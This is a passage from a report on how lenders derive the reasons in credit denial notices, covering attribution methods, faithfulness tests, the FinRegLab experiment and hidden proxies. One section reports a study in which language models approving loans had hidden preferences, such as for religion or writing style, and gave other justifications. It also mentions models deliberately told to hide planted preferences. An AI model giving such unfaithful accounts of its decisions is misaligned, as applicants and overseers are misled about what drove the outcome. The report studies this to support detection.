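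The choice of references can change the leading reason even when all of them are near the approval line. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and fitted gradient-boosted trees to them. They rejected the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants and compared each rejected applicant they studied with 50 people who had just passed. In one version, they drew the 50 at random from everyone who had just passed. In the other, they picked the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the two reached the same endpoint in the model's trees.

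One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 limit on revolving credit, which means cards and other credit lines that people can draw on repeatedly. The groups of inputs contributed as follows, in log-odds:

| Group of inputs | Against random near-passing applicants | Against similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (late payments) | +1.87 | +0.61 |
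| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Enquiries and new accounts | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly drawn people also used 53 per cent of their credit limits on average, so revolving credit could hardly explain why they passed and this applicant didn't. Only 54 per cent of them had any late payments, so delinquency became the leading reason. All of the similar people had late payments, and 40 per cent had an account at least 90 days past due, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so revolving credit became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with them. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons.

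Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large. Among all the rejected applicants they examined, switching to similar references changed the leading group for 32 per cent. Errors in the fitted model had far less effect, since replacing it with the true risk formula behind the simulation, while keeping the references fixed, changed the leading group for only about 7 per cent. Real credit records may behave differently from this simulation.

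The choice is especially important for proxies, because an input on which the two applicants match is not counted as a reason for the denial. Suppose a lender rejects a recent immigrant who has lived at one address for six months and has fairly high card balances. If the closest approvable profile has the same six months and lower balances, the notice will mention only the balances. This is useful to the applicant, since paying them down would have led to approval. But the model might also have approved the same person, with the same balances, after ten years at the address, and the applicant could not learn that from the notice.

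Barocas and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. Principal reasons, as the two official methods define them, identify where the applicant falls furthest below an average. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual could hide a decision that depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic, by directing attention to something the applicant can change. A reference close to the applicant therefore suits the notice's educational purpose but may make the notice a weaker check on discrimination. People who just passed but otherwise vary widely are probably a better reference for exposing a proxy.

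### Effects that take two inputs

Baseline Shapley divides any effect that depends on a combination of inputs among those inputs. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves and credit enquiries add 2.5.

Whichever of credit history and utilisation is swapped second gets all 4, and the other gets nothing. Each is second in half of the orders, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the stated problems. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the credit report, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

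A lender could instead rank each input by how much the score would improve if that input alone changed. This would put credit history and utilisation at the top, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant is bad on both. Changing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would assign zero to both, whereas baseline Shapley would assign half the penalty to each. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are sometimes a reason against using the Shapley ranking, but they do not offer a replacement rule.

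A notice with four reasons could have listed all four factors in the example, but a real model has many more inputs than that. Treating credit history and utilisation as one group would also have solved the problem, since the group would have received the full 4. However, lenders tend to group inputs by subject, and these two would normally be in different groups. A proxy that combines inputs from different subjects could be left out of the notice in the same way.

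### Putting the reasons into words

After ranking the groups, the lender must decide how to describe them. A high contribution from revolving credit does not by itself show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit (utilisation). In the case of the applicant with the $30,809 limit, the similar applicants had nearly the same average limit but about half the balance, so Sudjianto and Burakov suggested utilisation as a possible description.

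A more detailed reason can help some applicants and mislead others. FinRegLab gives the example of "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", which would alert someone who had never missed a mortgage payment to an error in their file. But it might lead other people to pay their mortgage first and neglect debts that would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer a broader phrase, such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". Lenders must include a principal reason even if the applicant can do nothing about it, as with a past bankruptcy.

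Lenders must also decide whether a reason should indicate a direction. The rules allow a bare label such as "length of employment", but Barocas and colleagues point out that this can be uninformative when a model does not consistently treat more as better or worse. They imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Similarly, the applicant with late payments and 53 per cent utilisation had an oldest account of more than 24 years. The age of their credit file was still the second-largest contribution against the random references, because the simulation treated newer files as less risky at high utilisation. Most people who read "length of credit history" in a notice would assume that theirs was too short.

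Upstart tries to avoid such mistakes by calculating how well a phrase like "balances too high" fits the applicant's figures, and choosing a different phrase if low balances were the problem. It also checks for missing data, so if an applicant didn't provide savings information and that lowered their score, the stated reason is the missing information rather than the savings themselves. The company has also described plans for a language model to group inputs with similar meanings and draft the phrases, with a person reviewing each draft. Checking whether a value was too high or too low could help expose a proxy, since "credit history too long" would be more likely to raise questions than a label that doesn't state the direction.

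### What the method takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explaining a decision by picking out a few inputs. One is that changing an input corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told that their income is too low may find a better-paid job, but that will also reset their length of employment, so the lender may refuse them again.

They also assume that the applicant cares only about this decision, but a worker who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in an old job just to build up a longer employment record. Other assumptions are that the model stays the same, that increasing a given input always moves the score in the same direction, and that the only outcomes are approval and denial. In practice, lenders retrain their models, and the changes that would get someone a loan may differ from those that would get them a cheap one.

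The remaining assumption is that a lender can compare different inputs fairly using only how they vary in its own data. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different reasons. Baseline Shapley partly avoids this problem because it measures every input by its effect on the score. But a lender that uses the closest approvable profile as its reference must still decide whether a year in a job is a bigger change than $5,000 of income.

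Most of these assumptions affect how useful the reasons are as advice, and matter less for exposing discrimination. The discretion that the procedure gives the lender is a more serious problem for that purpose. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders can use such choices to serve their own interests. A lender that did not want to print "length of residence" could try several reference applicants and groupings and keep a combination that ranked it fifth, without changing the model or misreporting any figure. The requirement that results be "substantially similar" to those of an official method limits this only loosely, because the official methods can disagree about the leading reason.

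## Whether the stated reasons match what the model did

A lender can follow that procedure correctly and still give the wrong reasons, because the calculation always produces a ranked list, even if the inputs at the top had little to do with the refusal. To check the reasons, someone has to change the applicant's inputs and see how the model's score changes.

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, which here is an applicant. Researchers have turned this definition into many different tests, which can give conflicting results for the same notice.

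### Three measures of faithfulness

Let s(x) be the model's score for a rejected applicant x, where a higher score counts more strongly towards refusal. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing the inputs:

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here I is a change to one or more inputs, and φ is the list of contributions the attribution assigns. The term φ·I is the fall in the score predicted from those contributions, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. The tester averages the squared difference between the two over many changes, and a lower average is better.

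Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the size of the contributions and test only the inputs that the explanation names:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named inputs removed)

A credit model needs some value for an applicant's income, so in practice "removing" an input means replacing it with the reference applicant's value. A low sufficiency figure is good because it means the score stays high when only the named inputs are kept, as it should if they were enough to produce the refusal. A high comprehensiveness figure is good because it means the score falls a long way when those inputs are removed, as it should if the refusal depended on them.

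Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They constructed a model with four inputs, called A to D here, that gives an applicant a score of 20. Replacing A alone lowers the score by 12, and replacing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three possible explanations do as follows:

| Contributions of A, B, C, D | Two reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
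|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that names A and B exactly predicts the effect of replacing any single input, so its infidelity is zero. But someone with this applicant's values for A and B, and the reference values for C and D, would score only 1, so A and B by themselves are far from explaining the refusal. B and C do better on that test, with a score of 7. Replacing both C and D lowers the score by 19, more than replacing either of the other two pairs, so C and D rank highest on comprehensiveness. The model is fairly ordinary, since a worse value for an input never improves the score.

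Such a proof shows that conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur in lending. Shanklin and colleagues think it would be a mistake to look for one correct measure, because a stated reason can be read in more than one way. "Length of residence" could mean that the refusal depended on the applicant's short residence, or that a short residence was enough to cause it. The choice between these meanings has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

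Shanklin and colleagues find that, for adverse action notices, the law supports using a reference applicant near the approval line, as explained earlier. It does not settle how to treat inputs that matter only in combination, because the CFPB's comments do not cover how a shared effect should influence the order of the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to score each comparison and how to combine the results.

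### The FinRegLab experiment

The main test on real credit data is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and two Stanford professors. It used records from one of the three national credit bureaus for just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Roughly half the applicants were for training the models and half for testing them. The models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on any card, or go bankrupt, within two years.

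The researchers built two simple models with 44 inputs each, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They also built two complex models with all 652 inputs, a larger neural network and a set of gradient-boosted trees. They picked 3,000 people for whom the boosted trees predicted more than a 10 per cent chance of default, and treated them as rejected. Five companies that sell explanation software named the four inputs that did most to cause each rejection. The researchers did the same with four versions of free software, making nine sets of answers.

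Six of the nine used SHAP, a popular package that estimates each input's contribution using Shapley values. Four of these picked the inputs that raised the applicant's risk the most. The other two picked the inputs with the largest effect in either direction, which could include facts in the applicant's favour. The remaining three used LIME, which scores many slightly altered versions of the applicant, fits a linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients to measure each input's importance.

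Nobody knew the true reasons for any rejection, so Blattner and colleagues tested the stated reasons indirectly. In a matching test, they looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often did, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In a perturbation test, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour where possible and measured how far the estimated chance of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four random inputs.

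| Model and tool | Matching applicants approved | Average change in chance of default | Rejected applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP (upward effects) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP (upward effects) | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
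| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools that used only upward effects did far better than chance, while LIME did little better than chance. Ranking by effects in either direction also worsened results. For the worst SHAP tool of that kind, 24 per cent of the matching applicants were approved. Lenders that use a complex model therefore have good reason to avoid some common tools.

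In the logistic regression results, SHAP did better on the matching test and LIME did better on the perturbation test, so faithfulness tests can conflict in practice as well as in a constructed example. The matching test resembles sufficiency, since it checks whether the named inputs are enough to predict a refusal, and the perturbation test is closer to comprehensiveness.

Even after the researchers improved the four inputs that the best tool had named, the complex models would still have refused 85 per cent of rejected applicants. Many of these applicants started far above the 10 per cent cutoff, and the researchers kept every change within the range of values in the data. But four inputs out of 652 also have limited influence, and Blattner and colleagues point out that the full effect appears only when related inputs change together. A notice can therefore name the four largest contributors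 correctly and still account for only a small part of the refusal.

The matching test also has a weakness that matters for proxies. Two people who are alike on four inputs tend to be alike on many others, so a tool can pass by naming an input that merely accompanies the real cause. Blattner and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the perturbation test on the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. For every SHAP tool that used upward effects, the named inputs moved the score more than their close correlates did. With LIME, they did so only 56 per cent of the time on the complex models.

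### Who took part and who paid

Seven companies took part in the wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. In the report, Zest AI says its software helps lenders make "more fair and accurate" decisions, and Stratyfy says its customers can provide "fair and transparent credit". Upstart, which lends rather than selling explanation software, promises "more accurate and explainable" notices in the title of its account of its method. All these companies have something to sell, and the experiment gives reason to doubt some claims of this kind, because two of the five companies that named reasons for rejections had tools in the weaker group. The report does not identify which company got which result, so a lender cannot use it to avoid the weaker tools.

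The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures, an investment firm that backs financial technology companies, paid for the project. According to FinRegLab, Flourish has also supported its general operations since it was founded. These funders would presumably benefit if regulators became comfortable with learned models. The report's unflattering findings about commercial tools make it more credible, but it would be useful for a group without such backing to repeat the test.

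The experiment also did not extend to real notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how lenders translate inputs into reason codes. A mistake in that translation would make a notice inaccurate however well the tool worked. The models had also gone through much less checking and revision than a lender's own models would.

### When two good tools disagree

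For the same applicant and the same complex model, any two of the four better SHAP tools agreed on average on only 1.8 of the four inputs, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Agreement was higher on the logistic regression, at 2.4 for the SHAP tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. One tool might name the change in all card balances and another the change in store card balances, and the notice might give both as "balances too high". Blattner and colleagues therefore sorted the inputs into 14 subjects, such as credit utilisation and severe late payment, and compared the tools' answers again. For the complex models, the better SHAP tools then agreed on an average of 2.25 of the four reasons. Two tools that had passed the tests could still produce notices about the same decision with nearly half of the reasons different.

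For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

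*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a paper with authors from Arthur, proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. A lender would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but the agreement would not show that the reasons were right, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### What an attribution cannot establish

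Other researchers have looked for limits that better software could not remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the score gap, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley-based methods generally have both properties. The paper proves that, if the models are flexible enough, an input's contribution may give no information about how the model responds to small changes in that input.

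Two models can produce the same attribution even if they respond differently to a change in the applicant's finances. Suppose a model's only input is utilisation, the share of the credit limit in use. The applicant uses 50 per cent and has a 12 per cent chance of default, while the reference applicant uses 20 per cent and has a 4 per cent chance. Utilisation is the only input, so it contributes all 8 percentage points of the difference, whatever the model does between those two values. In one model, the risk might rise steadily as utilisation goes from 20 to 50 per cent. In another, it might peak at 40 per cent utilisation and then fall, so that paying down a small part of the balance would make the applicant look worse.

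This weakens the notice more as advice than as a record. The contribution correctly describes the gap between two people, which is all a lender needs to name utilisation as a reason. A lender can also rule out the second model by requiring that risk never fall as utilisation rises, as the Wells Fargo researchers did for late payments and credit enquiries. The lender then knows the direction from how it built the model rather than from the attribution.

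Another limit arises when inputs carry much the same information. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful, stable (it survives retraining the model) and complete (it puts every pair of inputs in order).

Suppose that income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated. Training might produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the ratio. No ranking of the two by importance can stay the same for both models and be right about both, unless it calls them tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the results.

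Their theorem is about how important an input is across all applicants, so it does not prove that any individual notice is wrong. Their remedy would not suit a notice either, because the law requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, and an average over 25 models would describe models most of which had never scored the applicant. But retraining could plausibly change individual reasons too, so that someone who reapplied with the same finances received a different explanation. In the FinRegLab experiment, the inputs that the better SHAP tools named for the two complex models overlapped by only about 30 per cent, although both models had learned from the same data and each list could be accurate for its own model.

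### Models that people can read directly

Lenders could use simpler models instead of trying to explain complicated ones. With a points scorecard, nobody has to estimate how the model reached a score, because the score is the sum of the points. Lenders could also keep a modern model readable by limiting the number of inputs and preventing it from combining them in unexpected ways.

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, and the logistic regression in the FinRegLab experiment did. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, it gave the defaulter the higher risk 82 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the boosted trees. But a model can be easy to interpret without losing that much accuracy. One participating company submitted a model designed for interpretability, with only 20 inputs. The report does not identify that model's result,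 but the worst of the six company models scored 84 per cent, so it was at most about 3 points below the boosted trees. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the choice between restricting a model and explaining it afterwards as still debated, and calls for more research.

Readable models would remove most of the doubt about what the model did, but lenders would still have some choice in how to identify the reasons. The scorecard in the previous section gave different leading reasons under the two official methods, even though it was clear what the scorecard had done. Correlated inputs also remain a problem. Caraker and colleagues include Lasso, a method for building simple linear models, in their result because it tends to keep one of two similar inputs and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Someone reading the finished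 formula could see that it used income, but might not learn that the debt ratio would have worked equally well.

### Reasons from a language model

A lender can use a language model to word reasons that another calculation has already selected, as Upstart has planned, and a person can then compare the wording with the figures. If the language model instead makes the decision from the application and then explains it, the explanation is only more generated text and may leave out something that changed the decision.

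*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in this second role, using 2,500 invented loan applications. Another language model suggested details that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's sex or tone of writing. For each detail, it produced two versions of each application that differed in that detail. The researchers looked for details that consistently shifted approvals in one direction, then checked the models' reasoning in the cases where the decision had changed. They counted a detail as unmentioned if the model had cited it as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of those cases.

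All seven models had at least one such hidden preference. Five approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look acceptable in a notice.

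Most of the preferences about sex, race and religion favoured women and minorities, but some of the models' other preferences could work against immigrants. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved applicants with good English 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often, and applicants who wrote formally 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often. Both traits could be proxies for national origin, and the models seldom mentioned either as a reason.

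The models did cite many other details that affected their decisions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' demographics far more than the other models, though in loan decisions it typically added that they were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these disclaimers as mentions, so their count may have missed some preferences. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. On the loan task, QwQ-32B had the same number of unmentioned preferences as a related model without that training.

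Each model answered only once per version of an application, so a single changed decision could be chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. The two versions may also have differed in more than the intended detail, although for this and similar reasons the researchers discarded 42 per cent of the details they had considered. To check their method, they instructed one model to favour or penalise particular details without disclosing that it was doing so. The method found 34 of the 40 planted preferences.

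All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test used invented applications and did not include any lender's actual system. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to copy a language model's account of a decision into an adverse action notice without testing it. A lender could run the same kind of test as Arcuschin and colleagues, since it requires only the ability to submit altered applications.

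### Who should choose the method

Unlike anyone in these experiments, a lender facing a possible discrimination claim might be trying to mislead people. Krishna and colleagues note that earlier research has found that explanations of a discriminatory model can be made to look harmless.

A lender would not need to go that far, because methods applied honestly already give different reasons for the same decision. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and others, among the work showing that this ambiguity can let companies select explanations that are hard to contest. The lender can try several methods before choosing one, but the applicant sees only one short list of reasons and cannot compare it with the lists that other reasonable choices would have produced.

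Lenders have an interest in the outcome, so they should not have the final say over the method used to derive the stated reasons. A regulator could prescribe a method, but a poor choice might then stay in force for years. A milder rule would require lenders to choose a method before seeing its results and to explain the choice to examiners. Shanklin and colleagues favour reporting and justifying such choices so that others can challenge them. Regulation B's comments do not require lenders to do this.

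## Whether accurate reasons would name a proxy

Even if every reason a lender gives is correct and the reasons are in the right order, its model can rely heavily on a proxy that never appears in the notice.

Take a model that simply adds up a number for each input. Its inputs include the eleven fields from the earlier example, such as the applicant's phone contract and usual shops, which jointly signal which group a person belongs to. A rejected applicant differs from the reference applicant on all eleven fields, and each adds 0.10 to the log-odds of default. Four ordinary credit factors also count against the applicant:

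| Input | Added to log-odds | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.30 | 15% |
| Late payments | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Short credit file | 0.20 | 10% |
| Credit enquiries | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| Eleven fields, 0.10 each | 1.10 | 55% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

In a model like this, swapping a given input moves the log-odds by the same amount whatever the order of the swaps, so baseline Shapley gives exactly these figures. A notice with four reasons therefore lists the four credit factors. The eleven fields together supply 55 per cent of the gap, but each supplies only 5 per cent and ranks joint fifth.

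The omission can hide what decided the application. If the reference applicant has a 4 per cent chance of default, this applicant has a 23.5 per cent chance. The credit factors alone would have raised the chance only to 9.3 per cent, so a lender with a 10 per cent cutoff would have approved the loan if the eleven fields had not raised it further. The four reasons the applicant receives are true, but together they were not enough to cause the refusal.

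The rules don't clearly require more reasons, since a field that accounts for 5 per cent of the gap is hard to call a principal reason. The notice would have to list five reasons to include even one of the fields, and fifteen to include them all.

These figures assume a large difference between the groups. When the groups in the earlier example defaulted at rates of 8 and 12 per cent, knowing someone's group could change the log-odds by only about 0.45. If each of the eleven fields added 0.04 instead of 0.10, together they would supply a third of the gap instead of more than half, and they would be further from appearing in the notice.

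### Grouping the fields

Treating the eleven fields as one group would make them the leading reason, with a combined contribution of 1.10, but someone has to know that they belong together. Lenders tend to group inputs by subject. Suppose the fields cover four subjects, with three fields in each of three subjects and two in the fourth. Three of the subjects then contribute 0.30 each, as much as card utilisation, and the notice might include "purchasing history" and "type of phone contract" with no indication that they are related.

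Software that groups inputs by correlation would probably not find the proxy either. If two fields each match group membership 60 per cent of the time and are otherwise independent, the correlation between them is only 0.04. In the FinRegLab experiment, Blattner and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.17 between randomly chosen pairs of credit inputs, so the software would combine many other inputs before these two.

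The fields belong together only because each is related to the protected characteristic. A lender therefore needs data on that characteristic to identify this group of fields, but it generally may not ask for that data outside mortgage lending.

### Interactions and innocent labels

An accurate notice can fail to reveal a proxy if the proxy is spread over many inputs, if it lies in an interaction between inputs, or if the notice lists it under a label that sounds innocent.

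In the interaction case, the eleven fields are replaced by a rule that adds 0.24 to the log-odds when an applicant has a short credit file and regularly sends money abroad. Such a rule would pick out many recent immigrants. If the reference applicant has a long file and sends no money abroad, baseline Shapley splits the 0.24 equally between the two features. The short file then contributes 0.32 instead of 0.20 and moves from third place to first, while the transfers contribute 0.12 and do not appear in the notice. If the reference applicant has a long file but does send money abroad, baseline Shapley assigns the whole 0.24 to the short file.

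Either way, the leading reason is "length of credit history". That reason is accurate, but the model does not apply the extra penalty to people with equally short files who send no money abroad. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) gives a similar example in which income, sector and employment history together reveal an applicant's sex.

A neutral-sounding reason can conceal a proxy even when that input ranks first. In the earlier example of house moves, each move added 0.50 percentage points, of which 0.30 reflected national origin. A perfectly accurate attribution would show only the 0.50, because the model does not separate the two parts. The lender would print "length of residence" whether or not any of the 0.50 reflected national origin.

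### When a notice would name the proxy

A single strong proxy is a different matter. If one input carried the whole 1.10, it would be the leading reason by a wide margin, and the lender would have to disclose it however odd it looked. The outcome depends on how many fields share the 1.10:

| Fields sharing the 1.10 | Added by each | Proxy fields among the four reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1, in first place |
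| 3 | 0.37 | 3, in the first three places |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2, in third and fourth place |
| 7 | 0.16 | 1, in fourth place |
| 11 | 0.10 | None |

The duty to give reasons should therefore work reasonably well for detecting a lender that scores surnames or postcodes directly. Attribution can also reveal reliance on demographic inputs that other checks miss. The credit models in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) passed three standard measures of fairness between groups, but attribution showed that they relied heavily on age, education and marital status, often more than on financial inputs. These were separate, plainly named inputs, which are the easiest case for attribution.

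An obvious proxy such as surname is also the easiest for the lender's own staff to catch. Blattner and colleagues describe reviews in which lenders check individual inputs, partly to find proxies. A reviewer would probably flag "surname" before the model had scored anyone. The proxies that get through such a review are more likely to be weak and spread across several inputs, and a notice leaves those out.

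### Explaining a gap between groups

An adverse action notice compares one applicant with a reference applicant, but proxy discrimination is a pattern across many applicants. A lender that knows or can estimate everyone's group can use the same attributions to study the pattern:

contribution of input k to the group gap = average contribution of k in group B − average contribution of k in group A

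If the lender compares every applicant with the same reference applicant, the inputs' contributions to the gap between the groups' average scores add up to the whole gap.

In the example, a given field points to group B for 60 per cent of people in B and 40 per cent of people in A. Each field adds 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the gap, and all eleven add 0.22. Utilisation, late payments, file length and enquiries add nothing if the two groups have equally good credit records on average. In that case, a list of the ten inputs that contribute most to the group gap would consist entirely of proxy fields, although none of them appeared in the rejected applicant's notice, which was based on the same model and attributions.

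Real groups usually differ in their credit records, so ordinary factors will also appear in the second list. A large contribution is therefore a reason to examine an input, for instance by refitting the model with the protected characteristic, but it doesn't prove that the input is a proxy.

### Testing the tools on card applicants

The FinRegLab experiment covered this use of attribution as well as individual denials. The applicants' files did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated who belonged to a minority. Minority applicants made up about 20 per cent of the test data, and 22 per cent of them defaulted, compared with 13 per cent of other applicants.

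Six companies and the research team produced eleven sets of answers, each naming the ten inputs most responsible for the gap between minority and other applicants. Two sets used the calculation above, the difference in average SHAP values between the groups. Another came from training a second model to predict minority status, then multiplying each input's importance in that model by its importance in the credit model. Three sets ignored how much the credit model relied on an input. One of them listed the ten inputs that best predicted minority status.

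Blattner and colleagues tested the answers in two ways. In one test, they resampled the non-minority applicants until the three leading inputs had the same distribution in both groups. They then recalculated the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority approval rate divided by the approval rate for everyone else. In the other test, they left the mix of applicants alone and changed all ten named inputs in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. They then measured the gap in average predicted risk, in standard deviations:

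| Model | Rise in ratio, three named inputs equalised | Rise in ratio, three random inputs equalised | Risk gap before and after changing ten named inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.57 to 0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.57 to 0.18 |
| Boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.57 to 0.51 |
| Large neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.56 to 0.48 |

The resampling results are strongest for the two complex models, where the named inputs did about twice as well as random ones. But equalising one input also changes others correlated with it. For example, a sample in which both groups have equally many bankruptcies will also have more similar records of late payment. Blattner and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the result to the three inputs alone.

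When the researchers changed inputs in isolation, ten inputs accounted for most of the gap in the logistic regression, which had 44 inputs, but for little of it in the models with 652. One would expect this if a complex model spreads a disparity across many inputs, whether or not those inputs are proxies. For the boosted trees, changing the ten inputs worsened the adverse impact ratio from 0.63 to 0.51. Changing ten random inputs lowered it to 0.53, so most of the decline probably came from the way the test altered the data.

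In the resampling test with three inputs, tools that combined SHAP importance with a link to minority status beat random inputs 83 per cent of the time, while tools that ignored importance did so only 38 per cent of the time. An input can be closely related to race but hardly affect the score, so the inputs that best reveal race are not necessarily the ones that cause the gap.

Even the tools that used SHAP often disagreed. On the complex models, two of them shared an average of 2.1 inputs out of ten, or 3.6 after the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 subjects. The three most faithful tools, not all of which used SHAP, agreed more, sharing 5.7 inputs, or 6.8 after sorting. A lender with a good tool would therefore get a fairly stable account of the subjects behind the gap, but not of the specific inputs.

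Knowing the inputs did not give lenders an easy way to reduce the gap. Two companies recommended dropping the inputs they had named, and the researchers retrained the models without them. For the boosted trees, the better recommendation reduced the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the worse one reduced accuracy without reducing the gap. Results for the logistic regression were sometimes better, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with others. Automated searches for alternative models did considerably better than either recommendation. FinRegLab concluded in its later policy analysis that the most powerful ways to reduce disparities did not necessarily require explaining the model first.

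### Regulating a model through five inputs

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) report a more encouraging result in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They asked which few inputs a regulator should look at if it cannot study a whole model. They trained boosted trees to predict repayment, using 518 inputs from each of about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a card in 2012. They estimated minority status from names and addresses and kept it out of the credit model.

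Their imaginary regulator sees only a simple formula that summarises how the lender's scores vary with five inputs. It requires this formula to match one taken from a model it would prefer, which predicts repayment but also carries a penalty for differences between groups. The lender can comply by adjusting each score:

permitted score = lender's score − lender's five-input formula + regulator's five-input formula

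Everything the model does beyond the five-input formula is unchanged. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the five inputs. A general explanation uses those that best predict repayment, so it describes the model's average behaviour. A targeted explanation uses those that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority.

When the cutoff for approval was an 85 per cent predicted chance of repayment, the unregulated model's approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. The general explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points and the targeted one to about zero, with only a small loss of accuracy. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

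This seems to conflict with FinRegLab's finding that tools do badly if they consider only which inputs reveal minority status, but FinRegLab was looking for the inputs that had produced the existing gap. An input the model barely used was therefore a wrong answer. The regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box* instead changes how the scores depend on the five inputs, so it can use them to offset a gap that arose elsewhere in the model.

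For the same reason, success here does not show that the five inputs were proxies. The regulator wanted equal average scores, and the adjustment would remove differences due to income or debts as readily as those due to race that the model had reconstructed. The regulator would also have to build its preferred model first, which takes the lender's data and considerable skill.

The method works well only if a few inputs capture most of the difference between groups. They evidently did in these credit files, but five inputs would capture much less of a proxy spread across many inputs. In the earlier example, 101 weak fields together identified a person's group 98 per cent of the time, while any five of them did so 68 per cent of the time.

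### Holding one input constant

Hurlin and colleagues looked for the inputs responsible for the difference in approval between men and women. They gave every applicant the same value for one input, left the trained model unchanged, and tested whether approval was statistically independent of sex. They repeated the test for each possible value and flagged the input if any value made the difference statistically insignificant.

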